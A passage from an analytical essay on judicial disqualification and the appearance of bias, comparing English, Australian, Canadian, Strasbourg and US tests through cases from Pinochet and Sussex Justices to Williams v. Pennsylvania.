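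The Lords also didn't all give quite the same reasons. Lord Hope relied on how long and how close Hoffmann's connection with Amnesty had been, which are matters of degree. Lord Hutton thought that a judge's strong commitment to a cause could shake public confidence as much as a small shareholding. He cited an 1893 case in which a magistrate belonged to a religious council that opposed the renewal of drink licences. The council sent a solicitor to oppose a particular licence, the magistrate helped decide the matter, and the court disqualified him although nobody accused him of bad faith. It is much harder to establish how strongly a judge is committed to a cause than whether he owns shares, so the Lords gave up some of the certainty that had been the automatic rule's main attraction when they extended it to causes.

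### Trivial interests and the Australian objection

Within a year, English judges were limiting the rule. In *Locabail (UK) Ltd v Bayfield Properties Ltd* (1999, reported in 2000), three senior judges in the Court of Appeal accepted an exception for trivial interests. A judge may sit if the possible effect on them is too small to influence the decision either way, but courts should resolve any doubt in favour of disqualification. The judges also thought it undesirable to extend automatic disqualification further unless the principles behind it plainly required this, according to Maitland Chambers' summary.

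Bingham, one of the three, had written in 1995 that a judge with shares in a company would probably not stand down, or perhaps even mention the shares, unless the case could have more than a negligible effect on the judge's wealth. The exception brings English law closer to Taft's view, because it depends on whether the interest could influence anyone.

Olowofoyeku (2000), in *The Nemo Judex Rule*, argued against automatic disqualification altogether. In December 2000 the High Court of Australia refused to recognise it as a separate rule for financial interests, in two appeals about shares in the same bank, ANZ.

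In the first appeal, Justice Goldberg had told the parties that he might benefit from a family trust that held 8,000 to 9,000 shares in the bank. The bank was not a party, but it was helping to pay for the lawsuit. One side objected, but Goldberg continued to hear the case. In the second appeal, Justice Mandie had heard an 18-day trial in which the bank was a party. While he was preparing his judgment, his mother died and left him 2,400 shares in the bank. He ruled for the bank without mentioning the shares.

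The bank had more than 1.5 billion shares. If the case had cost it a million dollars, Mandie's portion of the loss would have been about $1.60. For a holding of 0.8%, like Cottenham's, it would have been $8,000. The losing borrowers conceded that the result could not have affected the value of Mandie's shares, but argued that owning them was enough to disqualify him.

Four of the seven Australian judges gave a joint judgment rejecting this argument. They thought the automatic rule was too narrow, because a judge's indirect financial interests or personal ties can be just as troubling as a direct financial interest. They also thought it was too wide, because many people now own a few shares in large companies, and a judge can own shares in a party without having anything to gain from the result. Courts had also disagreed about whether the rule covered every shareholding or only those that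 the case might affect, so it was not the bright line its supporters had praised.

The joint judgment replaced it with a two-step inquiry. The person objecting must identify what might lead the judge to decide the case on something other than its merits, and then explain how it might do so. As a practical test, a judge who owns shares in a listed company will normally have to stand aside if there is a realistic possibility that the result will change their value. Under this approach, Cottenham's decree would still have been set aside, but Goldberg and Mandie could sit.

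Justice Michael Kirby, in a separate judgment, defended the automatic rule for direct financial interests. He argued that it spares judges from estimating how suspicious their own investments look, spares the parties from asking intrusive questions, and gets judges into the habit of disclosing their interests. A judge who finds the rule inconvenient can sell the shares. Company directors and trustees have long been subject to strict rules about conflicts of interest, and Kirby feared that judges would seem self-serving if they relaxed the equivalent rule for themselves.

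Kirby was less persuasive on where to draw the line. He too would have excused interests that were indirect, speculative, or so trivial that an objection would be absurd, and each exception needs the kind of judgment that an automatic rule is meant to avoid. But he saw the difficulty with *Pinochet*, and declined to follow the Lords in extending the rule to causes, because an interest in a cause always has to be weighed. The Australian majority agreed that such interests mattered, and would have decided a case like Hoffmann's by asking how the connection looked to a fair-minded outsider.

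### The American ban on owning a single share

The United States went in the opposite direction. Federal judges once stepped aside only when their interest was large enough that a reasonable person might think it could influence them, but Congress replaced this standard with a flat ban. Under section 455(b)(4) of title 28 of the US Code, judges may not sit if they know that they, a spouse, or a minor child living at home have a financial interest in a party or in the subject of the dispute. The statute defines a financial interest as ownership "however small", with an exception for most holdings in mutual funds.

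Judge Richard Posner, whom Kirby quoted in *Ebner*, defended the ban in 1986. He admitted that it removes judges whose interest is too small "to sway even the most mercenary judge". But he thought that "occasional silly results may be an acceptable price to pay" for a rule that is easy for judges to apply and for the public to understand.

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that 131 federal judges had broken the law since 2010 by hearing a total of 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned shares. It had compared the judges' financial disclosure forms with their case records. About two-thirds of the judges' rulings on contested motions in these cases favoured those companies. Large companies with good lawyers may win about as often before judges who own no shares in them, so this doesn't show that the shares influenced the rulings.

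Many of the judges said that they had not known about the shares or had overlooked the conflict. These explanations make deliberate favouritism less likely, but they also show a practical weakness of any automatic rule. A ban on small shareholdings works only if judges keep track of what they own, and they are most likely to forget the small holdings that only a strict rule catches.

### Disclosure and consent

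In Britain, a judge with a disqualifying interest can usually still hear the case if the judge tells the parties about it and they agree. Lord Hope pointed out in *Pinochet* that the disqualification is therefore not strictly automatic. Lord Buckmaster, in a 1919 case about an arbitrator with railway shares, said that lawyers on both sides commonly agreed as soon as they knew the facts. A few judges were more cautious. In the 1850s Lord Wensleydale withdrew from a railway company's appeal because he owned shares in the company, although the lawyer did not object to his staying.

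Consent counts only if the parties give it freely and know all the facts. The prosecutors in Pinochet's case argued that he had given up his objection by first complaining to the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for extradition. Browne-Wilkinson rejected this argument because Pinochet's solicitors had learned of the directorship only on 8 December and still knew almost nothing about the charity. The directorship was on the public record, as Amnesty had pointed out to the press, but litigants do not normally search company registers for their judges' names.

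Disclosing a conflict of interest can have unwelcome effects. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent each volunteer a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, others when it was high.

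Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who profited from high estimates suggested about $20 if the estimators did not know about the incentive, and about $24 if they did. The estimators who were warned about the bias allowed for some of it, but not enough, so they made worse estimates and earned less than if nobody had told them.

Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and may have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. Only the second explanation could easily apply to judges. A judge does not need to exaggerate, because the parties have to obey the judgment and cannot discount it. But a judge who has disclosed some shares and heard no objection may feel that the matter is settled and stop watching for the shares' influence.

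The estimators also could not change their advisers. A litigant who can refuse consent is in a much stronger position, because they can reject the judge after hearing the disclosure. The experiment is therefore better evidence against disclosure alone than against disclosure with a veto. In Australia a litigant may have only disclosure. Goldberg disclosed his family's shares, heard the objection, and overruled it himself. The High Court approved, and held that judges have no enforceable duty to disclose such interests, although it is prudent to do so. Even a veto may protect litigants less than it seems to, because lawyers who regularly appear before the same judge may not want to offend that judge.

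Under American law, the parties' consent does not remove the bar on a judge with a financial interest. Section 455(e) lets them keep a judge whose impartiality an outsider might reasonably question, provided the judge first explains the problem on the record, but not one who owns even a single share in a party. If the rule existed only to make verdicts acceptable to the parties, their consent should be enough in both situations. Congress may have been protecting the confidence of the wider public, who have no chance to consent. Kirby had once doubted that parties could waive the right to an impartial judge, because it belonged to the public as well as to them.

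A judge who has a financial interest in a case can sometimes solve the problem by selling it. In an English case of 2000, a judge discovered during a long trial that he owned a very small number of shares in the bank before him. He told the parties and sold the shares at once. The customer suing the bank accepted his assurance that the shares would not affect him, but after the closing speeches asked him to step down. He refused, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. American law also lets a judge who discovers an interest after spending substantial time on a case keep the case by selling the interest, unless the result could substantially affect that interest. A sale removes the motive, but it cannot undo any influence the shares have already had on the judge's view of the evidence. Courts that accept a sale as a solution are therefore treating small shareholdings mainly as a temptation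 or an embarrassment, and not as a lasting source of error.

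## The appearance of bias: from the Sussex magistrates to the fair-minded observer

The most quoted sentence in the English law of bias comes from the case of the Sussex magistrates. The man with the conflict of interest had no vote in the decision, unlike Lord Hoffmann in Pinochet's case, and as far as anyone knows he said nothing about the case.

On 21 August 1923 a motorcyclist called McCarthy collided with a motorcycle and sidecar ridden by a man called Whitworth. A week later a Hastings firm of solicitors wrote to claim damages from McCarthy on Whitworth's behalf. The police then prosecuted McCarthy for dangerous driving before the local magistrates.

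English magistrates usually have no legal training, so a clerk advises them on the law. In this court the regular clerk was a partner in the firm acting for Whitworth. McCarthy's solicitor asked whether the clerk was on duty and was told that he had appointed a deputy for the day. The deputy was the clerk's brother and a partner in the same firm.

When the magistrates withdrew to consider their verdict, the deputy went with them, taking the notes of the evidence in case they needed him. They convicted McCarthy and fined him £10 and costs. His solicitor then objected to the deputy's connection with Whitworth, which he said he had discovered only as the magistrates were leaving the courtroom. The magistrates swore that they had decided without consulting the deputy, and that he had carefully avoided mentioning the case.

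In *The King v. Sussex Justices, Ex parte McCarthy* (1924), three judges of the King's Bench Division quashed the conviction. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, believed the magistrates but thought it did not matter what the deputy had actually done. He said that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done", and that nothing should create even a suspicion of improper interference. Hewart also thought the deputy's silence counted against the conviction. A clerk's job was to answer the magistrates' questions, and this one could not properly have answered any because his firm was pursuing McCarthy over the same collision.

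If the magistrates were telling the truth, the deputy contributed nothing to the verdict, so neither temptation nor a blind spot on his part can have affected it. Hewart's dictum therefore extends the rule to a case that only the legitimacy explanation fully covers. However, he would have let the conviction stand if McCarthy's solicitor had known about the deputy all along and kept quiet in the hope of an acquittal. The magistrates suspected the solicitor of doing this, but the judges rejected the suggestion.

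Oakes and Davies, in *Justice Must Be Seen to Be Done*, connect Hewart's dictum with a debate at the time about who should sit on the League of Nations' new international court. That debate was about independence, meaning the arrangements that protect a court from outside pressure. Lawyers now quote Hewart mainly on impartiality, a judge's attitude to the case being heard.

### Why courts rarely find actual bias

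Hewart never had to decide whether anyone was biased. Seventy years later, in the House of Lords case *R v Gough* (1993), Lord Goff admitted that a layman might wonder why courts don't simply find out. He answered that judges think it undesirable to investigate another judge's state of mind, and that the secrecy of the jury room largely prevents them from investigating a juror's. An investigation might not help anyway, because bias, he said, is "such an insidious thing" that people can believe in good faith that they were impartial and be wrong.

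This blind-spot explanation weakens the most obvious evidence, the judge's own assurance that he is impartial, because an honest judge with an unconscious bias will give the same assurance as one without. Litigants also have little chance to test it. According to New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008), a court may consider a judge's statement about what he knew and need not take it at face value, but nobody may cross-examine him on it.

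Groves points out that a finding of apparent bias also spares the court from condemning a colleague, because the court decides only what an observer might have thought. Justice Ian Callinan of the High Court of Australia conceded that in exceptional cases a claim of apparent bias may be a "polite fiction" for actual bias that is unconscious and impossible to prove. Some of the judges whom courts have disqualified for apparent bias were therefore probably biased in fact.

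### From "real danger" to "real possibility"

Hewart's word "suspicion" soon caused trouble. In 1955 a man convicted under the food laws challenged his conviction because the magistrates' clerk belonged to the county council that had prosecuted him. The clerk was not on the committee responsible, and had joined the magistrates only to advise on a point of law. The judges upheld the conviction. They said litigants were using Hewart's principle on "the flimsiest pretext of bias", and warned that constantly repeating it might suggest that looking just mattered more than being just.

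Lord Denning took the opposite approach in a 1968 case about a committee that set fair rents. Its chairman was a solicitor who had advised tenants in a similar block of flats, and the committee had set rents even lower than the tenants' own expert had suggested. Denning set the decision aside without finding that the chairman was biased. He said that confidence is destroyed when "right-minded people go away thinking: 'The judge was biased.'"

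By the 1990s some English courts were asking whether there was a real likelihood of bias and others whether there was a reasonable suspicion of it. Robert Gough's appeal allowed the Law Lords to choose between the two tests. A jury had convicted him of conspiring with his brother David to commit robberies, mostly of betting shops, and he was serving 15 years. The prosecution had dropped its case against David for lack of evidence. One of the jurors, Mrs Smith, lived next door to David, whom she knew as Steve.

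Mrs Smith saw David's photograph during the trial and heard a lawyer read out his address. She wondered whether he was her neighbour, but decided he could not be, because of the name. She recognised him only when he started shouting in court after the sentence. She swore that the connection had not influenced her, and nobody challenged her account.

Goff chose the test of whether there was "a real danger of bias". He preferred "danger" to "likelihood" so that courts would consider possible bias and not only probable bias. He saw no need to imagine a reasonable man watching, because the court itself "personifies the reasonable man" and knows facts that a spectator would not. Gough's barrister accepted that the appeal failed on this test.

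McCarthy would probably have lost under that test too. Goff said that when the complaint is about a clerk, the court must also ask whether the magistrates called on his advice and, if so, whether his bias infected their decision. Lord Woolf said that if Hewart really meant there was no danger of the deputy having influenced the magistrates, he should have let the conviction stand. Woolf added that Hewart's court had not heard full argument or taken time to consider its judgment.

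The High Court of Australia rejected Goff's approach a year later. It reasoned that if the rule exists to protect public confidence, courts should consider how the judge appears to the public. English judges moved the same way after October 2000, when the Human Rights Act began to require them to take account of the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. That December, the Court of Appeal's *In the Matter of Medicaments and Related Classes of Goods* (2000) proposed a "modest adjustment" to bring in an imagined observer. The Law Lords then had a chance to approve it in a dispute about council housing.

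### The auditor who investigated, announced and decided

In 1986 the Conservative majority on Westminster City Council, in central London, fell from 26 seats to 4. Shirley Porter, the council's leader, wanted to increase it by 1990. Her group planned to sell more council homes in eight marginal wards, believing that homeowners were more likely to vote Conservative. A barrister advised that the council could not lawfully sell 250 homes a year in those wards alone. The group therefore decided to sell enough homes across the whole city that 250 a year would be in the marginal wards.

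John Magill was the council's auditor. The law required him to consider objections from local voters, investigate them, decide whether anyone was guilty of wilful misconduct and work out how much they owed. In January 1994 he announced his provisional findings at a televised press conference. A stack of ring binders showing his firm's name stood on his desk, apparently protected by a security guard.

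The people under investigation asked Magill to stand down. He applied Goff's test to himself, found no real danger of bias, and refused in October, writing "I am not biased". He decided that three councillors and three officials had cost the council about £31 million. He made no finding of misconduct against three other people whom he had provisionally thought guilty. He later appeared in court to defend his decision.

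In the House of Lords case *Magill v. Porter* (2001), usually known as *Porter v Magill*, Lord Hope accepted that the complaint that Magill had been investigator, prosecutor and judge had some force. But the court that heard the first appeal could rehear the whole case and replace Magill's decision with its own, and it had done so fairly. The U.S. Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in the Monroeville case, holding that the prospect of a completely new trial did not excuse a biased first one.

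One difference is that the mayor of Monroeville was sitting as a criminal court, while Magill was an official doing a job that Parliament had designed. Administrative Law Matters' *The Problem with the Modern Law of Bias* explains that regulators often make, interpret and enforce the same rules, so courts could not hold them to standards meant for a detached judge. This flexibility makes it hard to predict how the courts will rule.

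Magill's press conference raised the question of apparent bias. Hope approved the Court of Appeal's proposal to replace Goff's "real danger" test. Courts should now ask whether a fair-minded observer who knew the facts would see "a real possibility" of bias. Hope gave no weight to Magill's assurances about himself, and thought the observer would have regarded the press conference as "an exercise in self-promotion". But Magill had stressed that his findings were provisional, and later showed this by changing some of them. The Law Lords therefore found no apparent bias and restored the order against Porter and her deputy.

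### The tests in other countries

Other courts ask similar questions, but they differ about whose opinion counts and how strong the doubt must be.

| Test | Whose view counts | What that person must think |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Hewart, 1924 | Anyone with a suspicion | Something improper may have happened |
| England, 1993 | The court itself | There was a real danger of bias |
| England since 2001 | A fair-minded, informed observer | There was a real possibility of bias |
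| Australia | A fair-minded lay observer | The judge might not be impartial |
| Canada | An informed person who has thought the matter through | The judge would more likely than not decide unfairly |
| Strasbourg's objective test | The court, looking from outside | The fear of bias is objectively justified |
| US federal courts | A reasonable person | There is reason to question the judge's impartiality |

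Higgins and Levy explain in *What the Fair Minded Observer Really Thinks About Judicial Impartiality* that the Australian test is easier to meet than the English one. Under this "double might" test, the objector has to show only that the observer *might* reasonably fear that the judge *might* not be impartial. The two-step inquiry from the bank-share cases limits the test, because a suspicion without an explanation is not enough. According to LSJ's *Settled yet unpredictable*, lawyers no longer dispute the doctrine, but its results still surprise them.

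Canada's test comes from a 1976 dissent by Justice Louis-Philippe de Grandpré, which the Supreme Court of Canada later adopted. The reasonable apprehension it describes covers unconscious unfairness by the judge, but the phrase "more likely than not" appears to set a higher threshold than the English or Australian tests.

The Strasbourg court has two tests of impartiality. The subjective test looks for actual bias in what the judge personally believed, and the court presumes that the judge was impartial until someone proves otherwise. Challenges under this test seldom succeed, so most cases are decided under the objective test, where the accused person's fears are important but not decisive.

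In the United States, section 455(a) of title 28 requires federal judges to withdraw whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". The model code of judicial conduct quoted in *Recusal Written Material* uses the same phrase. But the reason for doubt must ordinarily come from outside the case. In a radio interview published by BTPM (2012), the lawyer Steven Lubet gave the example of a judge whose anger at a defendant over something that happened during the proceedings would not count as bias.

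### Lunch with a witness

Suppose a judge sitting without a jury is hearing a homeowner's claim against a builder. Halfway through the trial, the homeowner sees the judge having lunch with a surveyor who has given evidence for the builder about the roof. The judge has yet to decide whether the surveyor was right. The judge explains that the two of them sing in the same choir, met by chance and talked only about music, and the surveyor confirms this.

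Under Hewart's words, the judge must step down because the lunch creates a suspicion. Under the 1993 test, the reviewing court would consider both explanations and, if it believed them, would probably find no real danger of bias. The judge could also stay under the Canadian formula, read literally, because few people would think that a shared hobby makes an unfair decision more likely than not.

In Australia the homeowner could point to the friendship and explain how it might lead the judge to prefer the surveyor's evidence. She would probably succeed, because she need only show that a fair-minded observer might think the judge might not be impartial. An American federal judge would probably have to withdraw too, unless both sides agreed on the record to let the judge continue.

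The outcome is hardest to predict under the present English test. The observer would know that the conversation was innocent but would disregard the judge's assurance of fairness. She might see a real possibility that the judge would find it awkward to reject a fellow singer's evidence.

The tests differ less when the facts are clearer. If the judge and the surveyor owned a business together, every test would disqualify the judge. If they were strangers who had shared the last free table, probably only Hewart's would. The Court of Appeal said in *Locabail* that Goff's test and the observer's view would give the same result in the overwhelming majority of cases, and that seems right.

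### The judge under another name

Goff thought that the court could play the part of the reasonable man itself. Critics of the later tests say it still does, because no observer ever gives evidence and the judges decide what the fair-minded observer knows and thinks.

Courts often assume that the fair-minded observer knows a great deal. Groves found that they had credited her with understanding the difference between a draft judgment and a final one and, in Canada, with full knowledge of Quebec's municipal courts. Kirby warned that a court which attributes all its own knowledge to the observer is only looking in a mirror. He later complained that judges had stretched her "virtually to snapping point".

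The 2002 English case *Taylor v Lawrence* shows how much the fair-minded observer's assumed knowledge can matter. The judge had told one party, who had no lawyer, that he had once used the other side's solicitors to draft his will. He did not mention that the same firm helped him and his wife change their wills, free of charge, the night before he gave judgment. The Court of Appeal held that the observer would not be worried, because she would understand the legal profession's traditions and how strongly they discourage bias. It accepted that the judge had not known the work would be free, but said it would have reached the same conclusion if he had.

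A person can know about a profession's customs without approving of them, but the court in *Taylor* treated knowledge as if it led to approval. Lady Hale, a Law Lord, warned that an observer who was an insider might have "the insider's blindness" to faults that outsiders easily see.

Higgins and Levy suggest that judges may also use the observer to bring in practical concerns. Replacing a judge halfway through a complex trial wastes time and money, and one English judge has said outright that the observer would take this into account. These concerns are sensible, but they have no bearing on whether the judge is biased. Judges also have a duty to hear the cases that come to them unless they have a good reason not to. Martin (2025), in *When to sit in judgement*, argues that this duty is just as strong in tribunals as in courts.

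Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia, has given the best defence of the observer. He conceded that the court makes the decision and that the observer "could never disguise" this. But he argued that she reminds judges to look at the situation, as well as they can, through the eyes of people who are not judges, and makes them identify the information they are relying on. Groves adds that outsiders have blind spots too, since they may not understand the practices they find suspicious. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission, some scholars would prefer to return to a test that openly depends on the court's own view. That would be more candid, but judges would lose the reminder to consider how the situation looks to others.

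### What members of the public think

In February 2019, Higgins and Levy asked 1,028 people in the UK and 1,036 in Australia when a judge should step aside. Some questions were simplified versions of real disputes. The table leaves out people who answered "don't know".

| Situation in the survey | Actual ruling | UK: disqualify / allow | Australia: disqualify / allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts free legal services from one side's law firm during the case | Allowed | 53% / 27% | 58% / 23% |
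| Judge in a Palestinian activist's asylum case belongs to a Jewish association whose members have criticised such activists | Allowed | 61% / 22% | 66% / 18% |
| Judge who attended a party fundraiser hears allegations against the rival party's officials | Allowed | 50% / 33% | 51% / 33% |
| Judge who made findings against a tobacco company hears another case against it on the same issue | Disqualified | 38% / 45% | 32% / 52% |

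The public was stricter than the courts in the first three situations and more lenient in the fourth, where the High Court of Australia had split three to two. Some things that judges and parties have in common worried few people. For example, only about a fifth thought that a judge in their sixties might be biased towards someone of that age who was complaining of age discrimination. By contrast, 55% in each country would have disqualified a Catholic judge from hearing a challenge to abortion laws, although the judges in *Locabail* could not imagine a valid objection based on religion.

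The survey is weaker evidence about informed opinion, because its short descriptions left out facts that the fair-minded observer would have known. The fundraiser question came from a dispute about Dyson Heydon, who was leading an Australian inquiry into trade unions in 2015. He had agreed to give a lecture at a Liberal Party event, but withdrew after public criticism and said he had not known it was a fundraiser. The survey, however, described a judge who had attended a fundraiser.

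Higgins and Levy told the people who wanted to disqualify the judge in the asylum case that there was no evidence she shared the other members' views. About a quarter of them then said she could hear the case. Counting everyone's latest answer, the UK result narrowed to 38% for disqualification and 36% against, and the Australian result to 40% and 34%. But the researchers gave this information only to people who already favoured disqualification, so it could only reduce support for it.

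The missing facts cannot easily explain the result on free legal services. The Court of Appeal had said that the judge could sit even if he had known the work was free, yet more than half of the respondents in both countries held the opposite view, which the court had called "unthinkable". Bassett and Perschbacher (2014), in *Perceptions of Justice*, similarly concluded that the law as a whole pays too little attention to appearances in all the common-law countries they compared. A pilot study in *Examining the Foundations of the Law of Judicial Bias* (2025) put real cases to lawyers and judges and to law students, who know some law but are not yet insiders. This approximates an informed observer better, but the pilot was too limited to support firm conclusions.

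A gap between courts and public opinion is a problem for the version of the legitimacy explanation that says the rule exists to make people actually accept verdicts. Courts would then need to know what people think, and they almost never ask. They protect the confidence a reasonable person *ought* to have. The public's trust may not depend much on the details anyway, since research described in the Federal Court of Australia's *Without fear or favour* found that confidence in Australian judges is generally high.

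### How guarding appearances can hide real bias

All these tests begin with something an outsider can see, such as a friendship, a lunch or a press conference, so a judge who despises one of the parties and keeps quiet about it will pass them. Magill, for example, could have formed the same views by January 1994, held them just as firmly, and told nobody until his final decision. The councillors would then have had much less to complain about, although his mind would have been no more open. By speaking in public, he at least gave them a chance to answer him.

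A strict rule about appearances may therefore teach judges to be discreet rather than fair. It can also remove judges who would have decided fairly. A court that relies on outward signs may think it has dealt with bias and stop looking for it. Higgins and Levy, in *Judicial Policy, Public Perception, and the Science of Decision Making*, object that the test ignores psychological research on how bias affects decisions. A court that used this research might worry less about press conferences and more about how people act after committing to a view.

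But a rule that required proof of actual bias would catch even fewer of the judges who hide it, and almost none of those who are unaware of it. The observer test can sometimes catch this second group. In a 2003 case reported by the online law library BAILII, a senior barrister appeared before an employment tribunal on which he had also served as a part-time judge. One or both of the lay members hearing the appeal had sat with him before. Nobody suggested they were actually biased, and they might truthfully have denied feeling any pull towards a former colleague. The Law Lords asked whether an observer would see a real possibility of subconscious bias, decided that she would, and told the tribunal to end the practice.

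## Reviewing one's own earlier decision: Williams v. Pennsylvania

The Law Lords in the employment tribunal case were guarding against a bias that honest people might not notice in themselves. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same concern to a judge who had ruled on a death sentence he had sought as a prosecutor. The judge stood to gain no money, so the case separates the blind-spot explanation from the motive explanation better than the cases about fees and shares do.

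In 1984 Terrance Williams, who was 18, and an accomplice beat Amos Norwood, a Philadelphia church deacon, to death. The trial prosecutor needed approval from the district attorney, Ronald Castille, to seek the death penalty. According to Maher's *Justice Doesn't Just Happen*, Castille received a page-and-a-half memo and approved the request with a handwritten note. The prosecutor told the jury that Williams had killed a kind man who had merely offered him a lift home. Williams was on death row from 1986.

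Castille later ran for election to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court. He told reporters that he had "sent 45 people to death rows" as district attorney, and Williams was one of the 45.

In 2012 Williams's accomplice said that prosecutors had told him to give false evidence about the motive and had secretly promised to write to the parole board for him. Williams's new lawyers also found notes in the prosecution's files showing that prosecutors had known Norwood sexually abused boys. The 1963 decision *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the defence. A Philadelphia judge found that the trial prosecutor had deliberately broken this rule. The judge halted the execution and ordered a new sentencing hearing.

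The state appealed to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, where Castille was now chief justice. Williams asked him to step aside or let the full court decide whether he should. Castille refused both requests without giving reasons, and joined a unanimous decision to reinstate the death sentence. In a separate opinion, he accused the Philadelphia court of having "lost sight of its role as a neutral judicial officer" and Williams's lawyers of an "obstructionist anti-death penalty agenda". He retired two weeks later.

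### What worried the majority

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the eight justices, asked, as Taft had, whether an average judge in the same position was likely to be neutral. He did not decide whether Castille himself was biased. He held that due process bars a judge from hearing a defendant's case after "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" in it. The bar covers every later question in that case and does not lapse, even after almost thirty years.

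Pennsylvania's lawyers described Castille's approval as a brief administrative act. Kennedy replied that whether to ask a jury for a death sentence is among the most serious decisions a prosecutor makes. He refused to assume that Castille had treated it as a formality, especially since Castille had taken credit for such sentences in his campaign.

SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* identifies several psychological effects in Kennedy's reasoning. A former prosecutor might be unable to set aside a personal interest in the outcome, might give too much weight to what he had learned about the case as a prosecutor, or might be so "psychologically wedded" to his earlier position that he "would consciously or unconsciously avoid the appearance of having erred or changed position". Much as Madison had, Kennedy put two explanations in one sentence. A judge may protect his record consciously, out of temptation,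 or unconsciously, because of a blind spot. But Kennedy also wrote that bias is "easy to attribute to others and difficult to discern in oneself", a claim that only the blind-spot explanation depends on.

Castille did have motives other than money. Kennedy thought a judge in Castille's position would find it hard not to take the finding of misconduct as a criticism of his former office and his own leadership. People sometimes defend their reputations deliberately. But Castille was about to retire and had no more elections to win.

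The tone of Castille's opinion may have hurt his side. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS* (2016) raises the question of how the case would have come out if he had "protested a little less". His anger shows that he felt strongly about the case, but not whether he realised that his feelings might be affecting his judgment.

### The judge who had been the grand jury

Kennedy relied mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Murchison* (1955). Michigan let a judge act as a "one-man grand jury" and question witnesses in private about suspected crimes. A judge investigating gambling and police bribery in Detroit decided that a policeman named Murchison had lied to him, and charged him with contempt of court. He brought the same charge against another witness, White, who had refused to answer without a lawyer present. The judge then tried both men in open court and convicted them. A Michigan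 statute barred him from trying them, but he held that it violated the state constitution.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, thought a judge who brings a charge becomes part of the prosecution and takes on at least some of a prosecutor's zeal. When Murchison's lawyer asked for a two-day postponement, the judge wanted to know about any alibi so that "we could do some checking and investigating ourselves".

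Black was also concerned that nobody could check the judge's memory, whether or not it was accurate. In convicting White, the judge relied on White's "almost insolent" manner at the private hearing, and admitted that the record did not show it. Nobody from the public had been there to contradict him, and White's lawyer could hardly cross-examine the judge who was trying the case.

Three justices dissented. They pointed out that a federal judge could punish contempt committed in open court on the spot, without any hearing, even though he had the same interest in convicting as the Michigan judge did. Murchison and White had received a full public trial. This argument is hard to answer if the concern is the judge's state of mind. Black's concern about memory better justifies treating the two situations differently, because other people can testify to what happens in open court.

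Castille's situation was less extreme than that of the Michigan judge, who had investigated, charged and convicted the same men over the same events, acting alone. Castille had approved one decision, decades earlier, in a case that other lawyers had prepared. Kennedy answered that a prosecutor in a large system may have less visible influence than a one-man grand jury but still have a significant effect on the case.

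### Why one vote was enough

Castille's vote was not decisive, since the decision was unanimous. In the 1986 insurance case that Cantrell's lawyers cited, the disqualified judge had cast the deciding vote, as had Lord Hoffmann in Pinochet's case. Pennsylvania argued that Williams should get no remedy because the other justices would have ruled against him anyway.

Kennedy held that the error was "structural", which means that a court must set the decision aside without asking whether the error changed the result. One practical reason was that judges discuss cases in private, and the Court did not want to question them about who had persuaded whom. The vote count would not show whether the judge had influenced the result, because a unanimous vote "may mean only that the judge was successful in persuading" the others.

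This argument holds whether Castille was tempted or had a blind spot. An honest judge with a blind spot may do more harm in private discussion than a tempted one, because he is obviously sincere and his colleagues have no reason to discount what he says.

Kennedy's other reason was that the appearance of bias damages the reputation of the whole court, not just of one judge. This legitimacy explanation applies even if Castille never discussed the case with his colleagues. The remedy fits this explanation better than it fits the argument about persuasion. Kennedy sent the case back to the same court, although some of its members had already deliberated with Castille and voted against Williams. He accepted that this might not give Williams complete relief, but thought it better than doing nothing.

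The Pennsylvania court ruled again in August 2017. Only four of its seven justices took part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. high court orders new death penalty hearing in '84 murder* (2017), and they split evenly. The Death Penalty Information Center explains that under the court's rules the tie left the Philadelphia judge's order in place, so Williams kept his new sentencing hearing. Dimes and Pinochet had gained much less from proving that a judge should not have sat. The court had gained new members since its earlier unanimous vote, so the change to a tie is weak evidence that Castille had influenced his colleagues.

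### The dissents

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, complained that the majority opinion "rests on proverb rather than precedent". He read *Murchison* narrowly, as stopping a judge only from deciding the same question, on the same facts, that he had already considered as an accuser. Castille had decided in 1986 whether to seek the death penalty, but in 2014 he had to decide whether the claim about hidden evidence excused Williams for bringing his challenge so late. Williams did not allege that Castille had known about the hidden evidence or had ever formed an opinion on the matter.

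In *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, Ford, whose organisation filed a brief supporting Williams, answers the remark about proverbs by citing Madison on judges in their own cause. But Madison was not discussing what due process requires.

Roberts's argument weakens the blind-spot explanation more than it weakens Kennedy's result. If Castille was committed to anything, it was the choice of the death penalty, and the appeal was not about whether that choice had been right. The majority's remark about criticism of his office supplies another reason he might have been biased, but that reason applies to more cases than Kennedy's rule does. Castille would have had the same interest in defending his office if a deputy had approved the death penalty without telling him, yet the rule would have let him sit because he would not have been personally involved. SCOTUSblog similarly argues that the majority's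 reasoning is broader than its rule.

One reply is that Castille was being asked to take away, at least for a time, the sentence he had sought, as the Federalist Society's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* points out. A person who has publicly counted that sentence among his achievements may be slow to accept any argument for cancelling it, even a new one. This reply seems right, although it depends more on the campaign than on the note.

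Justice Clarence Thomas dissented separately. He argued that the criminal case had ended almost five years before Castille joined the court, and that Williams's later challenge was a new civil proceeding in which Castille had never acted as a prosecutor. He also argued that the common law disqualified judges for a direct financial interest "and for nothing else", so due process could not require more in Castille's situation. He pointed to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which Chief Justice John Marshall ruled on the consequences of his own failure, as secretary of state, to deliver an official's commission. Thomas accepted that Castille's decision to sit might have been "unwise", but thought state ethics rules should deal with it.

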